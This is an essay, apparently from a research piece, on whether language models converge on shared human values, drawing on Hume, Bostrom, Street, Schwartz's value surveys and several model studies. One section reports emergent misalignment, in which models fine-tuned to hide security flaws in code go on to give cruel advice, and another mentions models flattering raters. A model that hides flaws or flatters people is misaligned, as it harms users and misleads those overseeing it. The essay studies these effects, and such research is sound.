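The is-ought gap takes its name from an observation by David Hume. In *Of Morals*, the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he noticed that writers on morality would reason for a while about what is the case and then suddenly begin to write about what ought to be. He asked them to explain how they could deduce the second from the first. For instance, the fact that everyone condemns betrayal implies nothing about what we ought to do unless we add a premise, such as that we ought to avoid whatever everyone condemns.

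The inference from shared concepts of value to shared values has a slightly different fault from deriving an "ought" from an "is", because its conclusion only predicts what models will value. Another remark of Hume's fits it better: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He was answering philosophers who thought that right and wrong were relations that any rational being could perceive. Hume argued that even if they were, these philosophers would still have to show that perceiving them moves the will of every well-disposed mind, however much the minds differ in other ways. But we learn what causes what only from experience, so nobody can prove such a connection in advance. By the same reasoning, we need experiments to find out whether knowledge of human values moves a language model.

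Hume also asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but will find the vice only by looking inward at a feeling of disapproval. A model can learn all of this from accounts of murders, but for the model, people's disapproval could be one more fact about them, like their yawning when they are tired.

According to Hume, no nation or individual has ever entirely lacked moral feelings, because these feelings are rooted in the human constitution. On this account, people respond alike because they share that constitution, which a biologist would call homology. Language models don't have it, so they would have to develop similar responses in some other way.

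### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applied a similar separation to machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could excel at all of these and use them only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

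Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on that view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a very intelligent agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might never form those beliefs. It might even work so differently from us that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

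Bostrom adds that objective moral facts would not refute the thesis, because an agent could reason very well about how to achieve its goals and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. We may call this preference irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly to satisfy it.

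*General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. It also argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it any of an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligent agent they could build.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy in practice to give a system a chosen goal. It also does not predict which goals are likely after training on human text. Bostrom allows that an AI built directly from a human template, such as a detailed brain emulation, might inherit human motives, although the process could corrupt them. A language model does not emulate any one person, but its training begins with text that people wrote. The thesis therefore refutes the claim that capable models must share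 human values, but models built in today's way may still usually share them.

### Could models discover moral truths?

A moral realist will object that the discussion so far leaves out moral facts. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of anyone's attitudes. If cruelty is wrong in this sense, good reasoners might discover that it is wrong much as they discover truths of arithmetic. Capable models would then agree about cruelty because they were right about it. To explain shared values, the realist must also hold that moral knowledge motivates whoever has it, or that something else supplies the motive.

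Street challenges the claim that we are likely to find such truths. She argues that natural selection had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that protected their offspring and returned favours left more descendants than creatures that took a threat to their lives as a reason to approach it. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males kill other males' young, our considered moral views would probably be different. A realist has to explain how this influence relates to the independent moral truths.

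If selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth about value, Street argues, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection cannot correct our values, because we can only test a value judgment against other value judgments, and selection shaped those as well.

The realist could reply that seeing moral truths helped our ancestors to survive. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation because a simpler one is available. Parents who value their children feed them, which helps the children survive whether or not it is true that they are valuable. As Chappell summarizes the resulting challenge in *Knowing What Matters*, many different moralities are coherent, and if moral facts played no part in causing our beliefs, it would be a striking coincidence for natural causes to have led us to the true one.

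The challenge is easier to apply to language models than to people because we know what pretraining rewards. If a document contains the sentence "Charity is a duty", pretraining rewards a model for predicting "duty" whether or not charity is one. A model can therefore track moral truth in pretraining only as far as the writers did. If selection misled those writers about morality, models trained on separate samples of their work would make the same mistakes. Asking the models to reflect would not obviously help, since they would draw their premises from the same writing.

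In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune offers a realist answer that doesn't require our ancestors to have perceived moral truths. Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Selection made people enjoy things that helped them reproduce, such as nourishing food and their children's welfare, and people tend to value what they enjoy. If so, most of what they came to value this way really is good, because it is pleasant. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony between evolution and value, and credits David Enoch with a similar answer that assumes survival is good.

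Street would object that the assumption about pleasure is itself a value judgment of the kind selection would favour. But Skarsaune argues by cases, so he does not need to prove the assumption. He accepts that if it is false, many or most of our beliefs about value are probably false, and he thinks realists should accept this anyway. He can therefore defend realism without showing whether the assumption is true.

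Even if Skarsaune is right, the harmony exists for creatures whose pleasures were shaped by selection. Models could benefit from it only indirectly, by learning what such creatures believe. The realist would then have reason to think that models had learned some true values from people, but not that they had discovered them independently.

Philosophers also dispute how much actual agreement matters. Parfit held that possible disagreement challenges moral beliefs much less than actual deep disagreement under ideal conditions. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) finds no argument for this claim and asks what new evidence we would get from learning that a view has actual advocates. The distinction matters less in practice for models than for people, because a developer who can describe a coherent dissenting model may be able to train one. If models agree only until someone does so, their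 agreement is weak evidence of moral truth.

### Natural abstractions and human values

A defender of convergent value formation can appeal to natural abstractions instead of moral truths. If human values are a summary that helps any learner predict human behaviour, capable models should find them in the data.

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, distinguishes the things humans care about from human values themselves. The things humans care about might include children, friends and music, and concepts of these help to predict many other things. Human values also include how much each of them matters and which should take priority when they conflict. Wentworth once gave a probability of about 70 per cent that the hypothesis is true and that the things humans care about are natural abstractions, and later raised it to at least 85 per cent. He was less certain that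 human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

The 85 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate that models will share our values, or even that they will all form the same concept of them. Cultural differences are one reason to doubt that the concept will be shared. Someone who moves to a society with a strict code of honour can learn to predict which remarks will cause a fight, but only by learning about that society, and they can learn the code without adopting it.

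Even if every capable model contains a compact representation of human values, something still has to connect that representation to what the model does. The hope is that a little further training could do this, because the model would already have the difficult concept and the developer would only have to point to it. But the training examples might point to something else.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a general version of this difficulty, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs both when someone sees a dog and when she sees a horse in poor light, its causes alone do not determine whether it represents dogs or something broader. They argue that what a state represents also depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Finding similar representations in two models therefore does not establish what either model represents.

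An internal state that is active for kind acts could represent kindness, whatever people praise, or whatever earns approval from the people who rate answers. These mostly coincide, but they differ when flattery would please a rater more than kind honesty. Two models with nearly identical internal states could behave differently in such cases if training had linked one model's behaviour to kindness and the other's to raters' approval.

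### Imitation without inference

Models may also acquire values without inferring them. Their training text contains judgments as well as facts. After the words "He robbed his own grandmother, which was", most writers would continue with disapproval, so a model that predicts well will do the same. If someone connects the model to tools and lets it act on what it writes, that disapproval can influence its actions. Training causes this behaviour, as upbringing does in children, and involves no deduction, so Hume's objection to deducing an "ought" from an "is" does not apply.

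This seems to me­rely describe what pretraining does, and it is the most convincing of the replies. But it makes a model's values depend on whose text the model imitates. If a corpus contains several groups of writers, a perfect predictor would approve of an act with probability

P(approve) = Σ P(group | context) × P(approve | group)

Suppose that 80 per cent of the relevant text comes from writers who approve of the act 90 per cent of the time, and the rest from writers who approve 10 per cent of the time. The model will produce approving text with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If we reverse the groups' shares, this falls to 0.26. If the prompt makes clear that the writer belongs to the disapproving group, the probability is 0.10 with either corpus. The corpus therefore sets the model's default judgment, but the context can override it. Post-training can also set the default,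 by making the model write as one kind of person whatever the prompt.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research as evidence of both effects. Training mainly on English text can tilt models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the tilt may persist in multilingual settings. Models also adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

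Imitation is compatible with both explanations of why models have similar values, since models can agree whether they imitate the same authors or different authors who share a view.

### Moral categories in model activations

Yu and colleagues tested whether models have internal moral categories and whether these affect the models' answers. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They compared seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with the post-trained version of each.

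For each foundation they assembled about 200 short scenarios, and they added a control set about breaches of social convention. A language model helped to write the scenarios and people checked them. The researchers recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, at the end of every scenario. They then calculated a direction for each foundation. For care, this was

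v = (average activation for care scenarios) − (average activation for the comparison scenarios)

To test whether the directions worked on ordinary writing, they gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, but withheld the labels. They measured how far each post's activation lay along each direction. If a model treats care as a distinct category, posts labelled as care should lie further along the care direction than other posts.

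All 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation showed some separation, with the two sets of scores between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations apart. The lower figures are weak, and the researchers reported the layer of each model with the clearest separation, which favours high results. Some of the separation may also reflect subject matter, since posts about care probably mention illness more often. Still, the base models already had these categories, so assistant training did not create them.

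Post-training changed the categories differently across model families. It made care 0.35 standard deviations more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity 0.25 standard deviations more distinct in Mistral-7B. It made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B and changed them little in Llama-3.1-70B. If similar assistant training makes models' answers alike, it evidently does so without giving every model the same internal structure.

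Yu and colleagues then altered the activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. To an activation h they added a multiple of the direction for one foundation:

h′ = h + αv

In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to α when α was positive and fell when α was negative. Answers to a separate questionnaire about values and to a question about political ideology also shifted in ways that research on people would predict. So the categories not only reflect what people say but also influence what a model endorses.

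However, pushing a model's activations along the care direction made it endorse care more, and pushing them the other way made it endorse care less, without any change to its weights. The same concept can therefore support opposite answers. The results also cannot distinguish convergent formation from shared bias, because all seven base models learned from large collections of web text that probably overlap.

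### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues provided another kind of evidence in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The paper reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, so that it behaves in ways people don't want well beyond that task. For example, a model fine-tuned only on answers that hide security flaws in code might also give cruel advice to someone who is ill. The fine-tuning examples would contain nothing about illness, so the model must have somehow connected hiding flaws with giving cruel advice.

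A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to behave well in some area is g + c, where g is common to all areas and c is specific to one. If g and each c start at 1, the tendency is 2 for both coding and medical advice. Fine-tuning then lowers the coding tendency to −2. Because g and the c for coding contribute equally to that tendency, ordinary gradient descent with one learning rate lowers each from 1 to −1. The tendency for medical advice is now −1 + 1 = 0, although no fine-tuning example concerned medicine. Without the common component, the model's medical advice would have stayed the same.

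When training on one kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly in other ways, this suggests that the model groups many kinds of bad conduct together, as it would if it had a general concept of good. But the model could also be grouping kinds of people rather than kinds of acts. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably callous in other ways, and a model could learn this from novels and news reports. Training on examples of sabotage would then make the model more likely to adopt a callous persona, without changing any general concept. Both explanations may be partly true, since writers need some idea of good conduct to portray a villain.

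On either account, the effect counts against the view that knowing what is good commits a model to it. The fine-tuned model may still know what people consider cruel, and this knowledge could explain why its behaviour became bad in so many areas. Researchers could test whether the knowledge remains by asking the model to judge other people's conduct before and after fine-tuning. If its judgments stayed accurate while its own behaviour became worse, the training would have changed what the model favoured and left its knowledge intact. If its judgments also became worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because the training might have damaged the model's concept of what is good or only made it answer as a callous person would.

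If models from several developers were fine-tuned on the same narrow examples and then behaved worse in the same other areas, that would suggest they group bad conduct in similar ways. Researchers would need to fine-tune each model on harmless versions of the examples to rule out general damage from fine-tuning. Even then, a common pattern could come from overlapping training data.

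## Values common to human societies as the source

If language models learn to express values by imitating the judgments in human writing, the values they share may simply be those common to human societies. This would explain the similarity only if different societies do value similar things and models don't agree with each other much more closely than people do.

### Ten values in a circle

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Schwartz identifies ten kinds of value that people in all cultures recognise. A value here is a broad goal, such as safety or pleasure, that guides someone's choices in many situations. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) traces the ten to three requirements of human life: people must meet their bodily needs, coordinate with one another, and keep their groups alive.

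The theory arranges the values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a place), benevolence, and universalism. People can easily pursue neighbouring values together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) describes two main oppositions. Self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, conflicts with self-transcendence, which includes benevolence and universalism. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition.

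According to Schwartz (2022), certain values, such as power and universalism, conflict in nearly all societies. A manager who wants to dominate his colleagues can't also treat them as equals, wherever he lives. But Schwartz's circle of values only describes which values conflict. Two societies, or two models, could both fit it perfectly and still have opposite priorities.

### A common order of importance

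Schwartz and Bardi therefore asked whether societies also rank the values alike. Respondents rated individual values, such as honesty or wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of the ten kinds of value. Their data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, plus about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and 19,000 college students from 54. The table gives the ranks, with American students listed separately.

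| Value | Goal | 13 national samples | Students in 54 nations | American students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= | 2 | 4 |
| Universalism | Welfare of everyone, including outsiders | 2= | 3 | 7 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Conformity | Restraint that keeps to social norms | 5 | 6 | 5 |
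| Achievement | Success by social standards | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tradition | Commitment to a group's customs and beliefs | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Power | Control over people and resources | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Schwartz and Bardi correlated each national sample's ten value ratings with the average ratings of the other samples. The mean correlation was 0.92, and it was 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. They tentatively explain each value's rank by its usefulness to a group. In their account, families break down without benevolence, so parents teach it early and often. Self-direction helps people solve problems and rarely hurts anyone, while the pursuit of power often means exploiting others.

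This argument for convergent evolution among societies faces the same difficulty as the argument about models, because societies may have borrowed their values from one another. Schwartz and Bardi checked whether nations resembled their neighbours more than the rest of the world. Outside Africa, correlations within regions were only 0.01 higher on average than those with the rest of the world, so local borrowing explains little of the similarity. The check can't detect worldwide influences such as modern schooling, which every teacher and student in the samples had gone through.

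### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) come to a similar conclusion from different evidence in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, a study of moral rules. They start from game theory, which distinguishes several problems that people can solve by cooperating, and use these problems to predict seven kinds of conduct that every society will consider good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting what others already possess.

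They then searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about these seven. All the judgments they found were favourable. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world. Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* quotes Curry's summary, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code."

Almost any large archive used to train a model would contain many texts that praise generosity to relatives and condemn theft. Such texts could explain why two models from competing companies both generate the answer that a son should look after his sick mother, even if neither model was copied from the other.

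### What these universals leave open

The items on both lists are very general. Nearly everyone may agree that people should help their group but disagree about who belongs to it. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, and they cite an earlier survey in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed it. In another survey, 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate. A model that had learned reciprocity as many societies practise it might advise someone to avenge a relative.

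The universals also don't determine what to do when they conflict. Curry and colleagues give the examples of thieves who loyally help one another to rob a bank and an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime. In their theory, the form of cooperation that serves the larger cooperative good should take priority. People can accept this and still disagree about which good is larger, for instance when an employee's brother has stolen from the firm.

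The sampling was also uneven. The South African national sample was employed white people in one town, the Chinese sample was factory workers in Shanghai, and North America had no national sample. When Schwartz and Bardi gave eight world regions equal weight, the order of values among teachers stayed the same. But the few African nations in the study differed most from the average, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Respondents in all the black African samples put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that this is because many people live closely together in large households and need strict rules. They also concede that rating abstract values on a numerical scale doesn't suit part of the world's population, and the data from some of these samples were less reliable.

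A high correlation can also hide different priorities. American students ranked universalism seventh and hedonism third, while students worldwide ranked them third and seventh. The rank correlation between the two orders in the table is 0.75, but the ratings from the student samples in the two North American nations correlated with the world average at 0.93. Much of that figure comes from benevolence being rated at the top and power at the bottom, as they are in almost all societies.

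### Ten models and 47 Americans

Huang and colleagues used Schwartz's values to compare five models from American companies and five from Chinese companies with one another and with people. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions for every post, one for each value. The researchers divided the twenty actions for each post into five questions with four options each, which gave 15,000 questions.

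In one post, a separated mother complains that her son's father is taking the boy to a party at his new partner's house without consulting her. The four options are to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, to insist on her right to be consulted, to focus on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, and to remind the father of the family's traditions.

A model's profile records how often it chose each of ten values, minus the 10 per cent expected from random choice. The profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00. The researchers also recruited 55 people born and living in the United States, and kept the 47 who passed attention checks. Correlations between pairs of these people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 across the scenarios and a standard values questionnaire. But the people's average profile in the scenarios correlated with the models' average profile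 at 0.99.

It looks as though every model has inherited the human average. To see why, suppose that person i has the profile

pᵢ = m + dᵢ

where m is common to everyone and dᵢ is that person's own deviation. If m and the deviations vary equally across the ten values, and different people's deviations are unrelated, two people will correlate at 0.5 on average. Averaging over 47 people cancels most of the deviations, so their average correlates with m at

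√(1 / (1 + 1/47)) ≈ 0.99

A model that had learned m exactly would therefore match the average person about as well as these models do, and two such models would match each other perfectly. A model could plausibly learn m from pretraining, because the corpus contains writing by an enormous number of people, and their peculiarities might cancel out in the same way.

### How much the correlations can show

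But the profiles are only totals. If one model chooses the benevolent option mainly in questions about family, and another chooses it equally often but mainly in questions about money, they will have similar profiles while giving different advice. The totals may also reflect which options sound sensible. Proposing a meeting is ordinary good advice, while insisting on one's rights as a parent is likely to start a quarrel. If the options that represent power usually sound this confrontational, nearly everyone will avoid them, however much they value power in their own lives.

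GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 both wrote answer options and were among the ten models tested. Four models showed no systematic preference for either one's options. That rules out one kind of favouritism, but it doesn't show how the models would have answered if people had written the options. The human participants had to choose from the same model-written list, which may have brought their average closer to the models'.

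The comparison between pairs of models and pairs of people is less fair than it looks, because each person answered only about 107 questions. Any given value was available in about 43 of them. If a person chose it a quarter of the time, the standard error of that share would be

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 43) ≈ 6.6 percentage points

A model that answered all 15,000 questions was asked about each value 6,000 times, so its standard error would be about 0.6 points. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 7 points across the ten values, the reliability of a profile is 49 / (49 + 44), or about 0.53, for a person and over 0.99 for a model. The profiles of two people with identical values would therefore correlate at only about 0.53 on average, compared with about 0.99 for two models with identical values.

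People gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4 per cent of the time, but this inconsistency can't easily explain the whole range. With ten numbers in each profile, most pairs of identical people would fall between roughly −0.15 and 0.87 by chance, and −0.79 is far below that. Huang and colleagues have published the raw results, so researchers could make a fairer comparison by dividing each model's answers into batches of 107.

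The questionnaire offers a partial check, because people and models all rated the same 40 statements. Every pair of models that didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated above 0.85, while Gemini's correlations with the others averaged 0.70. People again varied widely. The models therefore seem more alike than individual people, though the difference is smaller than in the scenarios. Some of that similarity may come from averaging, since each model's answers were averaged over five wordings and ten runs of each.

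Since all the participants were American, their average may differ from that of humanity. If models match it, the cause could be values found everywhere or the habits of American internet users. Comparing models with both American and Chinese respondents is a more direct way to distinguish these explanations. It would also help to give the scenarios to people in Uganda or Nigeria, where teachers' values differed most from the international average.

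### Larger models and loyalty

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that more capable models differed more from people in their moral judgments. If models become more alike by learning what people have in common, more capable models should be closer to people. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), which a representative sample of Americans had already rated in an earlier study. Each description violates one moral foundation, such as care or loyalty, or merely a social convention. For example, one of the loyalty descriptions is of an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

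The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing roughly as Americans did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American ratings, and in the same direction.

Values common to human societies can explain why models rate betraying one's group as wrong, but not why capable models from competing companies rate it as less serious than Americans do. Americans are only one society, and larger models might be exaggerating an order that most societies share, since universalism is near the top of the international ranking and tradition is near the bottom. But group loyalty and deference to superiors are also widely shared values, as they are two of the seven kinds of conduct that Curry and colleagues found societies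 approve of.

Kirgis calls the results preliminary, partly because they depend on a single human sample, and can't tell which stage of training caused the shift. One suggested explanation is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average. More specific moral questions can thus reveal differences that may not show up in a profile of ten totals.

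### Models among survey respondents

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also place models far from the human average. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, repeating each question in 625 invented situations that varied factors such as economic pressure and social hierarchy. They marked whether each question counted for or against any of Schwartz's ten values, then used these marks to score the answers of the models and of about 95,000 survey respondents.

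The respondents formed five clusters, the rarest of which contains about 10.5 per cent of them. Of the 12 leading models that Zhang and colleagues call closed-source, nine were nearest to this cluster. Six of the nine come from OpenAI, so they may represent few independent cases. The 12 models were on average 0.98 units from the global human mean, compared with 0.53 for a typical respondent. Ten smaller open models averaged 0.75, and only one was nearest to the rarest cluster.

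This doesn't directly contradict the correlation of 0.99, because a correlation ignores how strong preferences are. If people on average score three values at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and a model scores them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation is 1 but the distance is

√(0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28

Huang and colleagues also found that models had stronger preferences than people, but in much the same order. Both results would be consistent with models exaggerating the human average.

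But the studies disagree about which values come first. On Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, the models favoured self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and most rated stimulation low, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' results stimulation comes first for nine of the 12 leading models. Zhang and colleagues' conversion puts power second for the average survey respondent, while Schwartz and Bardi found it last in all three sets of samples. Zhang and colleagues' scores therefore probably measure something different from Schwartz's own survey. It would also be wrong to read much into the rarest cluster's high score for power, since a model outside the human range has to be nearest to some outlying group.

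Zhang and colleagues also report that models' answers vary less than people's. For 11 of 21 representative models, the answers across all the situations were less spread out than those of any national group in the survey. However, one model answering in 625 situations isn't equivalent to thousands of people each answering once. The models also differed considerably from one another, with distances from the human mean ranging from 0.41 for a small Hunyuan model to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

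### Agreement closer than that among people

Values common to human societies could explain why models generally put kindness above domination, condemn cheating and theft, and recognise the same conflicts between values. Models could learn all of this from almost any large collection of human writing, so they would not need a common corpus. But the people who wrote the text share these values too, and they still differ widely in their priorities. If models agree more closely than people do, something else must also be contributing to their agreement.

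Models may have similar values because each averages over many writers, which is compatible with convergent value formation. But the averages of different societies are not identical. If a typical nation correlates with the international average at 0.92, and nations' deviations are unrelated, two nations will correlate at about 0.92², or 0.85. Two models that had each perfectly averaged the writing of a different society should therefore also correlate at about 0.85. On the questionnaire, models other than Gemini were at least that similar to one another, while Gemini's average correlation with the rest was lower. The scenario correlations are much higher for every pair, though Huang and colleagues had no second country to compare them with. To reach 0.99 by averaging alone, models would probably have to average over much the same population of writers, which is close to what the shared bias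 explanation claims.

Averaging also doesn't explain why models give such a narrow range of answers when asked to represent different people. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) gave readers in 14 countries summaries of 14 novels and asked what lesson each story taught. They asked models the same question, telling them to answer as native speakers from those countries. The lessons from GPT-4o and Gemini were similar to the human ones, and human judges liked them. But the models' lessons varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values. Wu and Piper had replaced about 12 per cent of the human answers because they resembled AI output. This could have exaggerated the contrast, but the results held when they put those answers back.

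Models can produce more variety than this. For each of Schwartz's ten values, Yehudai and colleagues told seven models to imagine being a person who held that value strongly. Together, the answers reproduced the circular pattern of conflicts between values found in people. The match with human data was best when the researchers also included answers from models with no assigned value, to represent the 53 per cent of people who may have no single dominant value. The models had evidently learned about people with many different priorities, even though their usual answers reflect few of those priorities. A company that gives all its customers the same assistant removes much of this variety, and if several companies choose a similar character for their assistants, the models will agree with each other more than the people whose writing they learned from do.

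## Agreement on questions with no best answer

Models' answers about values are more alike than people's, but this may be partly because models tend to give the same answer to almost any question. Questions with no best answer can test for this tendency. Hundreds of trees are correct answers to "Name a tree", so if competing companies' models nearly all choose the same one, neither the truth nor a shared moral outlook can explain their agreement. Such agreement can suggest common sources, as shared functionless traits do in biology. But models may also have learned which tree people usually name, so we need to check whether models agree with each other more than people do.

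### One word from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 requests to 105 models from more than twenty developers. Nearly all the requests had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", with categories from cheeses to philosophers. One said only "Pick a word". In the full design, each model answered each request eight times in separate conversations. Because the answers were single words, Parikh could count exact matches instead of judging whether two texts meant the same thing.

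In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 per cent of the total. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees, "hammer" 95 per cent of the tools and "carrot" 92 per cent of the vegetables. When models could pick any word in English, they chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly chose the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup.

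When Parikh removed the one-word limit, oak still came first in 95 per cent of the replies, so the limit did not produce this agreement. Small or unusual models did not produce it either, since the 87 models from the major developers agreed slightly more than the whole panel.

Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unlikely the answer is given what the other models said:

s(a) = −log₂( (n(a) + 1) / (N + V) )

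Here n(a) is how often the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers, including the model's own. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers when naming a tree: 790 oaks, 20 maples, and 22 spread over eight other trees. A model that answers "oak" scores −log₂(791/842), or about 0.09 bits. "Maple" scores 5.3 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7.

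A model's score is the average over all its answers, measured in bits, and each extra bit means its answers are half as likely among the other models. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. The major companies' assistants mostly scored low, while models with light post-training or training to play characters scored higher. Reasoning before answering made models more conventional. In 25 models where users can switch reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 with reasoning and 2.10 without.

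Related models shared some of their unusual choices. After controlling for how often each model avoids the favourite answer and how rare its alternatives tend to be, Parikh found that a model's closest match came from its own family in 56 of 93 cases, compared with about 43 expected. Common descent therefore explains some of the rarer answers, but it can't be the main reason nearly every family gives an answer like "oak".

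### Do models exaggerate human habits?

A preference for common words does not seem to explain most of this agreement. Parikh calculated that if a program chose among the models' answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in text, the models' favourite answers would have an average share of 12 per cent. Their actual share was 63 per cent. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables named. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

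However, the test counts every use of a word, and "potato" may be common mainly because people write about meals. A model answering "Name a vegetable" could depend instead on how often people give a word as an example of a vegetable. The result rules out the simplest frequency explanation, that models' answers follow how common a word is overall, but models may still have learned people's typical examples.

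Parikh compared the models' answers with the first item each American student gave when listing members of various categories around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. The procedures differed, because the students expected to give long lists and each model answered several times. But the gap remained when Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full data, the most common answer then made up 75 per cent of the models' answers and 34 per cent of the students'.

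A defender of convergent formation can reply that oak really is a typical tree for people. It was the first answer of 31 per cent of the students, so the models may have learned a real human pattern and taken it to an extreme. This needs only a modest exaggeration. If people give answer a with probability p(a), a model that sharpens their preferences gives it with probability

q(a) = p(a)^k / Σ p(b)^k

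where the sum covers all the answers and k is greater than 1. Suppose 31 per cent of people say "oak" and the rest divide equally among seven other trees. With k = 4, the model says "oak" 93 per cent of the time. Two models could learn this pattern from entirely separate texts and still agree almost perfectly, so strong agreement does not by itself show that they share a corpus.

But sharpening keeps answers in the same order, and the models' order often differed from the students'. The top answer matched in only 5 of the 14 categories. When asked for a fruit, 14 per cent of the students named "orange" first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange", and models that didn't answer "apple" usually answered "mango". The models were therefore not just exaggerating these students' habits. They may have been exaggerating another group's habits, since American students in 2004 are a poor sample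 of the people who write on the web. Still, 92 per cent of the models' votes went to answers that at least one student had given.

This only partly fits the simplest prediction of convergent formation, that models agree on arbitrary questions no more than people do. Many of the answers come from people, but something in how developers make models makes answers that are common among people nearly universal among models.

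### When the agreement appears in training

To find out when this happens, Parikh tested open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning is the stage that trains a model on example answers. The table shows each version's average surprisal in bits. A lower score means the version's answers were closer to those of the 105 models.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
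|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference in all three. Part of the drop is misleading, because base models often continue the request instead of answering it. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning left this figure at 68 per cent but raised the favourite's average probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

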